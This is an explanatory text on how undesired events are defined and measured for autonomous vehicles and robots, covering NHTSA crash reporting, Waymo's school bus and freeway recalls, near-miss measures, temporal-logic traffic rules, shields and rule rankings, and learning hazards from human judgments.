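In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal rules for reporting crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lists the companies that must report and defines which crashes they must report. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive driver. The agency uses the reports to look for safety defects. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up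 to $27,874 per day for each violation.

### The federal definition of a crash

Under the order, a crash is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can be involved without touching anything if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact.

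NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting program, explains that the agency wanted a broad and objective definition so that companies would make few judgment calls. "Physical impact" mostly achieves this. "Contributed" is less objective, but an allegation is enough, so a company cannot leave out a crash just because it disagrees about the cause.

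The order applies if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash therefore still counts if the system hands control to a person just before impact. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover and for confusion about who is driving. But the data may not show whether the system or a person was driving at impact, and IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by insurers, asked the agency to record this separately.

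A company has five days to report a crash after learning of it if:

- someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user";
- an airbag deploys;
- a vehicle needs towing, if the crash involved an automated driving system.

A crash can be reportable no matter who is injured or whose car is towed. For example, a company has to report a crash within five days if the other car's airbag went off, even if the robotaxi is undamaged.

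Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. They must report a crash if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They must also report a crash with less damage if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. A crash has to meet either the damage condition or the involvement condition, although *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) describes the rule as if it had to meet both. If a car backs into a parked robotaxi and causes $1,500 of damage, the robotaxi company has to report it.

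### Four scenes

The table applies the order to four invented scenes. In each, the automated system is on, nobody goes to a hospital, no airbag deploys and no vehicle needs towing.

| Scene | Is it a crash? | Federal report |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary robotaxi and causes $800 of damage | Yes | None |
| A robotaxi clips a post and scratches its own door | Yes | Monthly |
| A robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other | Yes | Monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000 |
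| A robotaxi misses a pedestrian by 20 cm | No | None |

The first scene would have required a report before June 2025. According to AAMVA, the earlier version of the order set no minimum damage for monthly reports and made no exception for a robotaxi hit by another vehicle. So the number of reported crashes could have fallen that summer even if robotaxis drove no better than before.

NHTSA introduced the exception to filter out cases in which another vehicle runs into a stationary robotaxi, but the robotaxi may have stopped for no good reason. Virginia's transportation department (VDOT, 2026) cites 2021 research by Noah Goodall, which found that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind at five times the national average rate. VDOT wants companies to report low-speed rear-end collisions because they may be early signs of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't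 there. AAMVA adds that an automated system may have a defect if it could have moved out of the way and didn't, even when the other driver caused the collision.

NHTSA replied that it still receives reports of the severe cases and that, after reading thousands of reports, it finds those about minor collisions less likely to be useful. It is probably right about individual reports, since one minor collision is weak evidence about the software. But VDOT and AAMVA are interested in patterns, and fifty minor collisions that each followed an unexplained stop would be strong evidence of a defect. The exception removes some of the reports needed to find such a pattern.

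In the third scene, the robotaxi may drive away undamaged, and its company has to report the collision only if it learns of it. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organization, objects to this dependence on "notice". It cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Robotaxi companies monitor their fleets much more closely, but a collision between two other cars can happen after the robotaxi has moved on.

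The fourth scene remains outside the definition even if the pedestrian jumps back, falls and breaks a wrist on the pavement, because the order, read literally, requires an impact with a vehicle.

### Why the regulator refused near-miss reports

In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the reporting program. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (Marsh, 2026), Kent Marsh, who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, suggested counting near misses. He argued that the word "crash" mixes failures a manufacturer can fix with events it cannot influence, such as another driver hitting a stopped car. He proposed a category of safety incidents that would include any near miss the system "was expected to avoid", and a separate category for crashes the system prevented.

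In May, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses and successful interventions. It wrote that such reports "would increase the reporting burden", and that new types of report would conflict with its aim of focusing on the incidents that had most helped its investigations.

Requiring companies to report near misses could add a lot of work. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers, and expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year. If companies also had to report ten near misses for every crash, and each report took as long, they would spend another 108,500 hours a year on reports, compared with the 19,208 hours the whole program takes now.

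Marsh's proposal also doesn't give a distance or time that separates a near miss from a successful stop. If a robotaxi brakes hard and stops 20 cm from a pedestrian, one company could report a near miss because the car came too close, while another could report a success because it stopped in time. Higher values of one of his proposed measures, miles driven per prevented crash, mean fewer preventions per mile, not more as he writes. A fleet with ten preventions in a million miles scores 100,000, while one with a hundred scores 10,000.

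Most of the other commenters who wanted more data asked for something other than near-miss reports. VDOT and AAMVA wanted more minor collisions reported, and Consumer Reports wanted fewer redactions and a stricter duty to detect crashes. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans surveyed said companies should have to report collisions "or other incidents that jeopardize safety". The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many people would support near-miss reports alone.

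NHTSA's objection is convincing if every close call would require a two-hour report, but weaker if the car's computer automatically produces a short record, as California chose for hard braking. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so the question of reporting close calls may come up again.

### The same fleet, counted by severity

IIHS wanted NHTSA to collect fewer minor cases. For a study comparing driverless cars with human drivers, IIHS researchers excluded 25% of the unique crash records they examined because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. They then excluded 78% of the rest because they were milder than the crashes people usually report to the police, which left about 17% of the original records.

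The researchers had good reason to exclude so many crashes. A person who scrapes a post in a parking garage seldom calls the police, but a robotaxi company has to report the scrape. Comparing all robotaxi reports with police records of crashes by human drivers would make the robotaxis look far worse than they are. The 585 mild crashes excluded in the second step may still help an engineer find a fault.

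Crash counts also need to be divided by miles driven. NHTSA warns on the program's public data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that the figures are not adjusted for mileage, so a company may have more crashes simply because its cars drive more. VDOT and IIHS asked for mileage figures, but NHTSA declined because it uses the program to find defects, not to compare companies.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), researchers at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, compared crash rates over 7.1 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.68 for human drivers, which is 55% fewer. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.6 and 2.80, or about 80% fewer. Waymo's advantage over the same miles looks much larger when only crashes with reported injuries are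 counted.

The injury rate of 0.6 per million miles is based on about four crashes, so one more would have raised it by roughly a quarter. Waymo's later figures, which cover 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025, are more reliable. It reported 80% fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark and 91% fewer with a serious injury or worse. These are the company's own comparisons, but they are good evidence that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do on similar roads.

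Each outcome has its own weakness. An injury counts only if someone reports it, and not everyone reports a sore neck. An airbag either deploys or doesn't, so counts of deployments depend less on reporting, but a car can injure a pedestrian without setting one off. Kusano and colleagues later examined 56.7 million miles and also found fewer airbag deployments than in the human benchmark. Serious injuries matter most but are rare, and deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A company would change its software many times over that distance.

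Because the worst outcomes are so rare, researchers have looked for measures that need no crash.

### Time to collision

The most common such measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car following another, it is

TTC = gap / (v_r − v_f)

where v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. If a robotaxi at 15 m/s is 20 meters behind a car at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 20/5 = 4 seconds. If the rear car is no faster than the front car, the time is infinite, because the gap never closes.

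Researchers count a near miss whenever the time to collision drops below a chosen threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. Calculating the time to collision requires only positions and speeds, which a robotaxi measures continuously.

Time to collision is calculated assuming constant speed, so it misses some dangerous situations. When one car follows another at a distance of 10 meters, both driving at 25 m/s, their time to collision is infinite, the same as if they were a kilometer apart. Yet the rear driver has almost no time to react if the front car brakes.

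Time to collision can also fail to flag the pedestrian in the fourth scene. If the robotaxi's path passes 20 cm to one side of a person standing still, the two are not on course to touch, so the time is again infinite. If the person walks across the car's path, researchers can instead use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. A pedestrian who clears the lane half a second before the car arrives has a post-encroachment time of 0.5 seconds. Neither measure covers a car that passes very close to someone standing at the curb, so that case would require a minimum sideways distance.

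### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, dropped the assumption of constant speed. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It gives the smallest gap from which the rear car can still avoid a collision if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows:

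d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least braking it must then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Take the two cars at 25 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the half second before it responds, the rear car travels 12.75 meters and speeds up to 26 m/s. It then needs 26²/8 = 84.5 meters to stop. The front car stops in 25²/16 = 39.1 meters. The minimum distance is

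d = 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 m

so a gap of 10 meters is far too small. Under these assumptions, the rear car would hit the front car while going about 9.7 m/s (22 mph) faster.

Most of the 58 meters comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front car. If both brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 15.9 meters. The choice of b therefore determines whether following at 40 meters counts as a violation. Designers of drone filters face the same problem when they choose how strong a wind to allow for. A cautious value protects against more situations, but if a robotaxi leaves 58 meters in heavy traffic, other cars will pull into the gap.

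### How the model assigns blame

RSS also determines who is responsible for a collision. It sets minimum distances both along the road and sideways, and a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close in both directions. Each car must then make a "proper response". For the rear car in the example, this means braking at 4 m/s² or more after the response time. If the cars collide, whichever car failed to respond properly is responsible.

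The required response depends on how the danger arose. If a car was following too closely in its lane, it has to brake. If a car drifted towards another beside it, it has to correct its sideways movement. A robotaxi is therefore not to blame just because another car swerved into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules that would prevent all collisions if every road user followed them, and would at least ensure that a self-driving car never caused one.

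This way of assigning blame works badly for phantom braking. The formula allows for the front car braking at up to 8 m/s² for any reason. If a robotaxi brakes that hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, then under the model, the driver behind is at fault for following too closely. That may be a fair way to divide the repair bill, but the robotaxi still has a defect that its engineers should fix. Under the federal order, a robotaxi is involved in a crash if its braking contributed, whoever is to blame. The federal approach is better for finding defects, apart from its exception for cheap damage when another car hits the robotaxi.

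### California's braking events

California adopted a rule that needs neither a crash nor a judgment about blame. Under section 227.66 of the state's 2026 testing regulations, California DMV requires a company to report each time the automated system brakes so that:

- the car slows by at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph);
- the deceleration exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second;
- the car is driving itself on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

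A deceleration of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity, enough to throw a bag off the seat. A stop must meet both of the first two conditions to count. Braking at 5.2 m/s² for half a second slows the car by only 2.6 m/s, so that stop doesn't count unless it lasts a little longer. Braking at 6 m/s² for half a second slows the car by 3 m/s, which just qualifies.

The report contains the time, the place, the loss of speed, the highest braking rate, the distance to the object that triggered the braking, and the closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. For example, a car that starts braking 15 meters from an obstacle while closing in at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The company must also state what the system identified as the reason for braking. One of the options is "no recognized object", which could reveal phantom braking.

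The requirement began in late August 2026, 120 days after the new rules took effect. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying to move from testing to public service must also submit its braking events from the previous 12 months.

Because the definition is numerical, a computer can apply it without an engineer or a lawyer. This answers much of NHTSA's objection about the burden, and two companies with the same recording would have to give the same answer. But the rule excludes roads with lower speed limits, where many pedestrians are, so a company would not have to report a robotaxi that stops hard for a child on a 25 mph street.

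A more basic limitation is that the rule is based on what the car did rather than how much danger there was. If the robotaxi in the fourth scene detected the pedestrian late and braked hard on a 35 mph road, California gets a report. If it never detected the pedestrian and drove past at a steady speed, it was more dangerous, but neither the state's braking reports nor the federal reports include it because it neither braked hard nor crashed.

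A company could also reduce the number of braking events by making its cars brake later or more gently. That would be an improvement if the cars were reacting to shadows, but not if they were reacting to people. Hard braking is sometimes the best action, so a learner should not automatically receive a penalty of 1 each time it happens. The reports are more useful for finding moments to examine than for scoring performance.

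### Do near misses predict crashes?

The best-known evidence comes from human drivers. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers in Virginia fitted about a hundred cars with cameras and sensors and recorded roughly two million miles of ordinary driving. They counted an event as a near crash if someone had to make a rapid evasive maneuver to avoid a collision. They had usable data on 69 crashes and 761 near crashes, or about eleven near crashes per crash.

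*Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used these data to test whether near crashes could stand in for crashes. Drivers who had more near crashes also tended to have more crashes, and the researchers found no sign that the two had different causes. Including near crashes made risk estimates more precise because it added many more events, but it tended to understate how much factors such as inattention raise the risk of a crash. One possible reason is that inattentive drivers are less likely to make the evasive maneuver that turns a potential crash into a near crash.

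Hard braking also has some predictive value. Simons-Morton and colleagues (2012) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers for 18 months and counted sudden braking, sharp turns and other abrupt movements. A driver's rate of these events had a correlation of 0.60 with their rate of crashes and near crashes. This evidence is useful but partly circular, because drivers often brake hard to avoid a crash, and the same maneuver could then count as both an abrupt movement and a near crash.

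These results support collecting near misses, but their numbers may not apply to robotaxis. A teenager who often brakes hard is probably inattentive or driving too fast. A robotaxi may brake hard because it is cautious, because its software detects objects that aren't there, or because other drivers cut in front of it. The ratio of near misses to crashes could also change with every software update, since a new version might brake for shadows more often without necessarily hitting more pedestrians.

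Data collected under California's testing rules could help show whether braking events predict crashes. Companies must report braking events, crashes and the monthly mileage of each car. Researchers could check whether cars with many late braking events per mile later have more crashes, and whether braking for "no recognized object" predicts collisions from behind. The reports would need to identify the software version, because otherwise researchers might compare the near misses of one version with the crashes of the next.

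## Robotaxis on public roads: broken rules and blocked roads without a crash

A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus while children are getting off breaks a law meant to protect them. If it hits nobody, there is no crash to report, because the federal definition requires an impact. In 2025 and 2026, events without a crash led to federal investigations of Waymo, three recalls and a ban from California's freeways.

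### Passing stopped school buses

A US school bus has a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. On most roads, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until it folds back in.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after learning from a media report, rather than from its crash reports, that a Waymo car had driven around a school bus. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which NHTSA sent to Waymo, describes the incident. With nobody in the driver's seat, the car went around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, then drove down the bus's left side past the stop arm. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

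Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form companies file when they recall a product. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the update.

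Each software release tests a whole policy on public roads, and this one introduced a violation that the previous version did not commit. Waymo's engineers noticed the increase in October and installed a correction on every affected car between November 5 and 17. The company filed the recall on December 10, after the cars had been fixed, so no one had to bring in a car. The filing listed 12 citations and no collisions.

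The Austin school district had counted more incidents. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's count of 19 in an email to Waymo and asked whether the company had stopped driving while school buses were running, as the district had requested. In one incident, according to a district letter quoted by GovTech, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service near schools because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

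### Did the recall work?

On January 12, 2026, two months after the correction, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars from a distance. The query was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, but nobody was hurt.

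The priority feature apparently played no part in this case. The car had stopped and would presumably have kept waiting if the assistant had answered correctly. Correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented the assistant's wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to determine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This doesn't show whether incidents became more or less frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, from mid-September to mid-November, while the rest of the school year lasted more than six. For example, if there were ten incidents before the correction and fifteen after it, most would have come after, even though the monthly rate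 had fallen by half. NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. The first event Waymo later traced to the defect, in September 2025, led to no citation.

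The company also compares its cars with human drivers, and its safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. People do it often. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12, four of them before the Waymo car. But a software defect, unlike one person's bad habit, affects every car that runs the same version.

### Closed freeway lanes

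In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped its freeway service, changed the software to correct both problems and resumed the service on June 25.

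According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and three times on November 9. Another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Highway 280 in San Francisco as it tried to pass police who were carrying out a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them.

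Starting November 11, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo emphasized that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything at the Highway 101 construction site. It then paused freeway driving in every other market. On November 19, it filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy yet, so the cars stayed off freeways.

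The other covers intersections where a person directs traffic, and it did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed that software update on November 6.

The DMV and Waymo can both be right about the facts. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the text of the new state rules, defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur, or get worse, if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete, so nobody has to have been hurt already. Road workers behind cones rely on drivers to stay out, and a car that enters at speed gives them little time to move. The DMV had good reason not to wait for an injury after a failed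 correction and eleven more entries.

The ban may also make some passengers less safe if they switch to ordinary taxis for freeway trips, because Waymo's figures show that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But those figures cover all kinds of crashes and do not measure the danger to a worker in a closed lane.

### How many cars?

Press reports give different numbers of vehicles, mostly because they refer to different documents.

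| Document | Subject | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 |
| Recall, July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| Recall query, November 2026 | School buses, after the correction | 2,895 |
| Two recalls, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes; traffic directed by hand | 4,488 each |

The first two figures come directly from Waymo's filings. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) and Rivers both give 4,488 for November, which Rivers says appears to be the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the November recalls at 3,871. That is the July figure, so the number probably came from the earlier filing.

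St-Pierre (2026) writes in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that the school bus query covers nearly three quarters of the company's vehicles. The older number may also explain this claim, because 2,895 is 75% of 3,871 but only 65% of 4,488.

These numbers count the cars that could have made the mistake. Only eleven entries into closed lanes prompted the recall of 4,488 cars.

### Who gets the ticket?

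A police officer can ticket a human driver who illegally passes a school bus, but a driverless car has no driver to ticket. California's 2026 rules therefore created the Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance, which an officer issues to the company when its car allegedly violates the state vehicle code or a local traffic ordinance while driving itself.

Police records of traffic violations include undesired events that crash reports miss, such as an illegal turn on an empty street. Existing traffic law also defines what counts as a violation. But a violation is counted only if an officer learns of it, so a company's total depends on where its cars drive and how closely the police watch them, just as the number of takeovers depends on the safety driver. Illegally passing a school bus is unusually easy to detect because many buses have cameras that record passing cars.

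Notices also don't distinguish violations that endanger someone from those that don't. A car that rolls through a stop sign at 1 mph on an empty road and a car that passes a stopped school bus could each result in one notice.

### When stopping is the undesired event

Stopping is the safe choice for most of the machines in earlier sections, and robotaxis also use it as a fallback. The state's rules call this the "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

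A car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance and delay a patient's arrival at the hospital. The patient may be worse off even though no vehicles collided. The definition of an imminent hazard can cover this because it includes making a severe injury worse.

California requires companies to report "vehicle immobilizations". A car is immobilized if it is operating without a driver, stops in an active travel lane of a public road and can't continue driving itself, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or by remote control. The California DMV limited the definition to driverless cars. If a car has a test driver, that person can take the wheel.

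This definition depends on how the car gets moving again, not on whom it delays. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes, then drives on by itself after advice from a remote assistant, does not count as immobilized, because the assistant did not drive it. A robotaxi that breaks down on an empty street and needs a tow truck does count as immobilized, even though it delays nobody.

Something like the first case happened on a large scale in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and Waymo cars stood still at intersections. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm this, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. A car that waited for its answer and then drove on would not meet the state's definition. A report based on how long the car stopped and how many vehicles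 were behind it would reflect the harm better.

The new rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. During such an order, a car should not stop and wait inside the area.

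### Writing a traffic rule for a machine

A law that requires drivers to stop for a school bus leaves a lot to common sense. A program needs exact rules for how soon the car must stop, what counts as stopped and when it may go again. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules that adds words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for specifying how programs should behave.

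Take the rule "after a stop arm appears, remain stopped until it is withdrawn". A moving car can't stop instantly, so assume that it has three seconds. In temporal logic, the rule is

□( appears → ◇[0,3] ( stopped W withdrawn ) )

The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with [0,3] means "at some time within the next three seconds". W is a weak form of "until", explained below. Under this rule, whenever a stop arm appears, the car must stop within three seconds and stay stopped until the arm is withdrawn. Because the "until" is weak, the arm need not ever be withdrawn, so a car that keeps waiting for a bus that has broken down with its arm out still follows the rule.

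The rule depends on what happened earlier, so the current camera image is not enough. If a truck briefly hides the bus, the program must still have a record that the arm was out. It keeps this record with a small automaton that has a few modes, such as "no arm", "stopping" and "holding". The automaton switches from "holding" to "no arm" only when the program detects that the arm has been withdrawn. A learning program receives the mode as part of its state, because otherwise its input could be the same in two situations that require different actions.

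Losing sight of a signal is also a practical problem, as the collision involving the obstructed officer suggests. Under an "until" rule, if an officer tells the car to wait and then disappears behind a van, the instruction to wait still applies.

### By how much was the rule broken?

So far, the only possible results are that the car keeps the rule or breaks it. A robustness score also measures by how much. It is positive if the car keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it, and a score further from zero means a larger margin.

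The car counts as stopped if its speed v is at most 0.2 m/s, so its score for "stopped" at each moment is 0.2 − v. The score for an "always" rule is the lowest score over the period the rule covers, because one bad moment is enough to break it. For an "eventually" rule, which only has to be met once, it is the highest. The score for the stop-arm rule is therefore the lowest value of 0.2 − v from the third second until the arm is withdrawn.

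Suppose the arm appears at second 0 and is withdrawn at second 10. The table gives the speeds of three cars in m/s.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Car B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Car C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −2.8 |

Car A waits and follows the rule. Car B rolls forward a little and stops again, so its worst moment is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Car C, like the cars in the school bus recall, stops and then drives off while the arm is still out, and scores 0.2 − 3 = −2.8. A yes-or-no cost for the whole encounter would be 1 for both B and C.

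The first event in Waymo's filing would also score badly. The car slowed to 5 mph (2.2 m/s) and went on without stopping, so its score would be −2.0 or lower if the arm was out for more than three seconds.

Such a score is useful for training because it can show improvement from one attempt to the next even when both break the rule. But it depends only on the worst moment. A car that crept along at 0.5 m/s for the entire wait would score −0.3, the same as Car B. The score also measures speed rather than danger, so it would be the same if a child were in the road. When a designer combines rules measured in different units, such as meters and meters per second, the result depends on how the designer scales them.

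The score also depends on accurate observations. In Austin on January 12, the assistant told the car that the signals were off. A score calculated from that answer would miss the clear violation that a score calculated from the bus's cameras would show. An independent recording therefore improves the score more than a slightly more precise formula would.

### Shields

A score gives the learner feedback after a violation, whereas a shield prevents violations by blocking any action that would break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute a shield automatically from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings.

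The program treats the problem as a game against the surroundings, much like the drone's game against the wind. It finds all the situations from which the car can keep the rule whatever happens next, and permits only actions that keep the car in those situations. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or let it choose freely and replace any forbidden choice with a permitted one. It should interfere only when it has to, so that the learner can still explore everything else.

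When a car is waiting at an extended stop arm, the shield only lets it hold still. The shield matters more before the arm extends. Suppose a car that can brake at 3 m/s² is approaching a stopped bus whose arm is still folded in. To slow to 0.2 m/s within three seconds of the arm extending, the car must be going no faster than 3 × 3 + 0.2 = 9.2 m/s, or about 21 mph. The shield therefore keeps the car from accelerating past that speed near the bus, even though the car has not yet broken a rule. At 12 m/s, the car would already be in an unrecoverable state.

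A shield lets the car learn without ever breaking the rule, which a penalty cannot do. But like the drone's filter, it depends on its model. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1 m/s², 9.2 m/s is far too fast.

A shield must also leave the car at least one permitted action at every moment. If an ambulance comes up behind the car waiting for the school bus, one rule requires the car to stay and another requires it to move, so a shield that enforces both rules leaves no permitted action.

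### When two rules conflict

A more common conflict involves a solid line, for example when a van has broken down in the car's lane and the only way past is across the line. Human drivers usually wait for a gap and go around. A car that never crosses a solid line stays behind the van and becomes another obstacle.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed ranking the rules by priority. Each planned path gets a score for how badly it would violate each rule. The program compares two paths on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next only if they tie. Designers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other when they have no good reason to put either first.

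Suppose the car can either wait behind the van, blocking the lane for 600 seconds, or wait 20 seconds for a gap and then spend 6 seconds across the solid line to go around. Neither option leads to a collision, so they tie on the top rule. In a strict ranking, the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. If the rule against crossing a solid line ranks above the rule against blocking the road, the car waits the full 600 seconds. If the blocking rule ranks higher, the car goes around, but it would also cross a solid line to reduce blocking by a single second.

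This strictness is right for collisions, since no amount of saved time should justify hitting someone, but it works badly for rules further down the list. One solution is to count blocking the road as a violation only after, say, 30 seconds, and then rank that violation above crossing the line. Another is to add up the lesser violations with weights, so that a long delay can justify a short time over the line.

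Learning programs have used such rankings in simulation. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, built a rulebook into the reward and adjusted it to the situation, so that a simulated car could learn when to make an exception to a traffic rule. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, arranged the aims of driving in a hierarchy and added a measure of risk based partly on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, their reward led to 21% fewer collisions on average than the rewards they compared it with. Neither result shows that a ranking will work on a real street, where many more rules apply.

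Waymo's filings suggest that ranking is a problem in practice as well as in theory. Before the school bus recall, the software ranked clearing the way for a priority vehicle above staying stopped, and the correction reversed that order. The July recall gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. That is sensible when workers are present, but it could be wrong if a truck swerves towards the car and the only escape is an empty lane behind the cones.

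A correct ranking also doesn't help a car that fails to recognize the cones. Waymo named both kinds of error in July and tried to correct them, but its cars entered closed lanes eleven more times that fall.

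## Household robots: hazards learned from people and language models

Robotaxi designers can start from traffic law, but nobody has written a similar list of rules for a kitchen. Carrying a full cup of water over a laptop is an undesired event, but carrying an empty cup over the laptop or the full cup over the sink is fine. A designer could never list every combination of object, place and condition, and different households would want different lists. Researchers have therefore tried to learn undesired events from people's judgments, labeled images and language models.

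### Judging behavior that never happened

People can often recognize a dangerous action when they see it, even if they would never have thought to list it. But if the robot must perform the action before anyone can judge it, it may already have spilled water on a laptop. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoided this by asking for judgments of imagined behavior. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model on recorded movements to predict the result of each action. It then uses the model to generate short sequences of behavior, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

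From these labels, a classifier learns the probability p of each category, and the reward for a step is

R = p(good) R_good + p(neutral) R_neutral + p(unsafe) R_unsafe

The designer still decides how bad an unsafe step is, even though the user decides which events are bad. Suppose the designer sets the three constants to 1, 0 and −10. A step that is 80% likely to be good and 20% likely to be unsafe is then worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the robot avoids it. If the designer had chosen −2 for unsafe steps, the same step would be worth 0.4.

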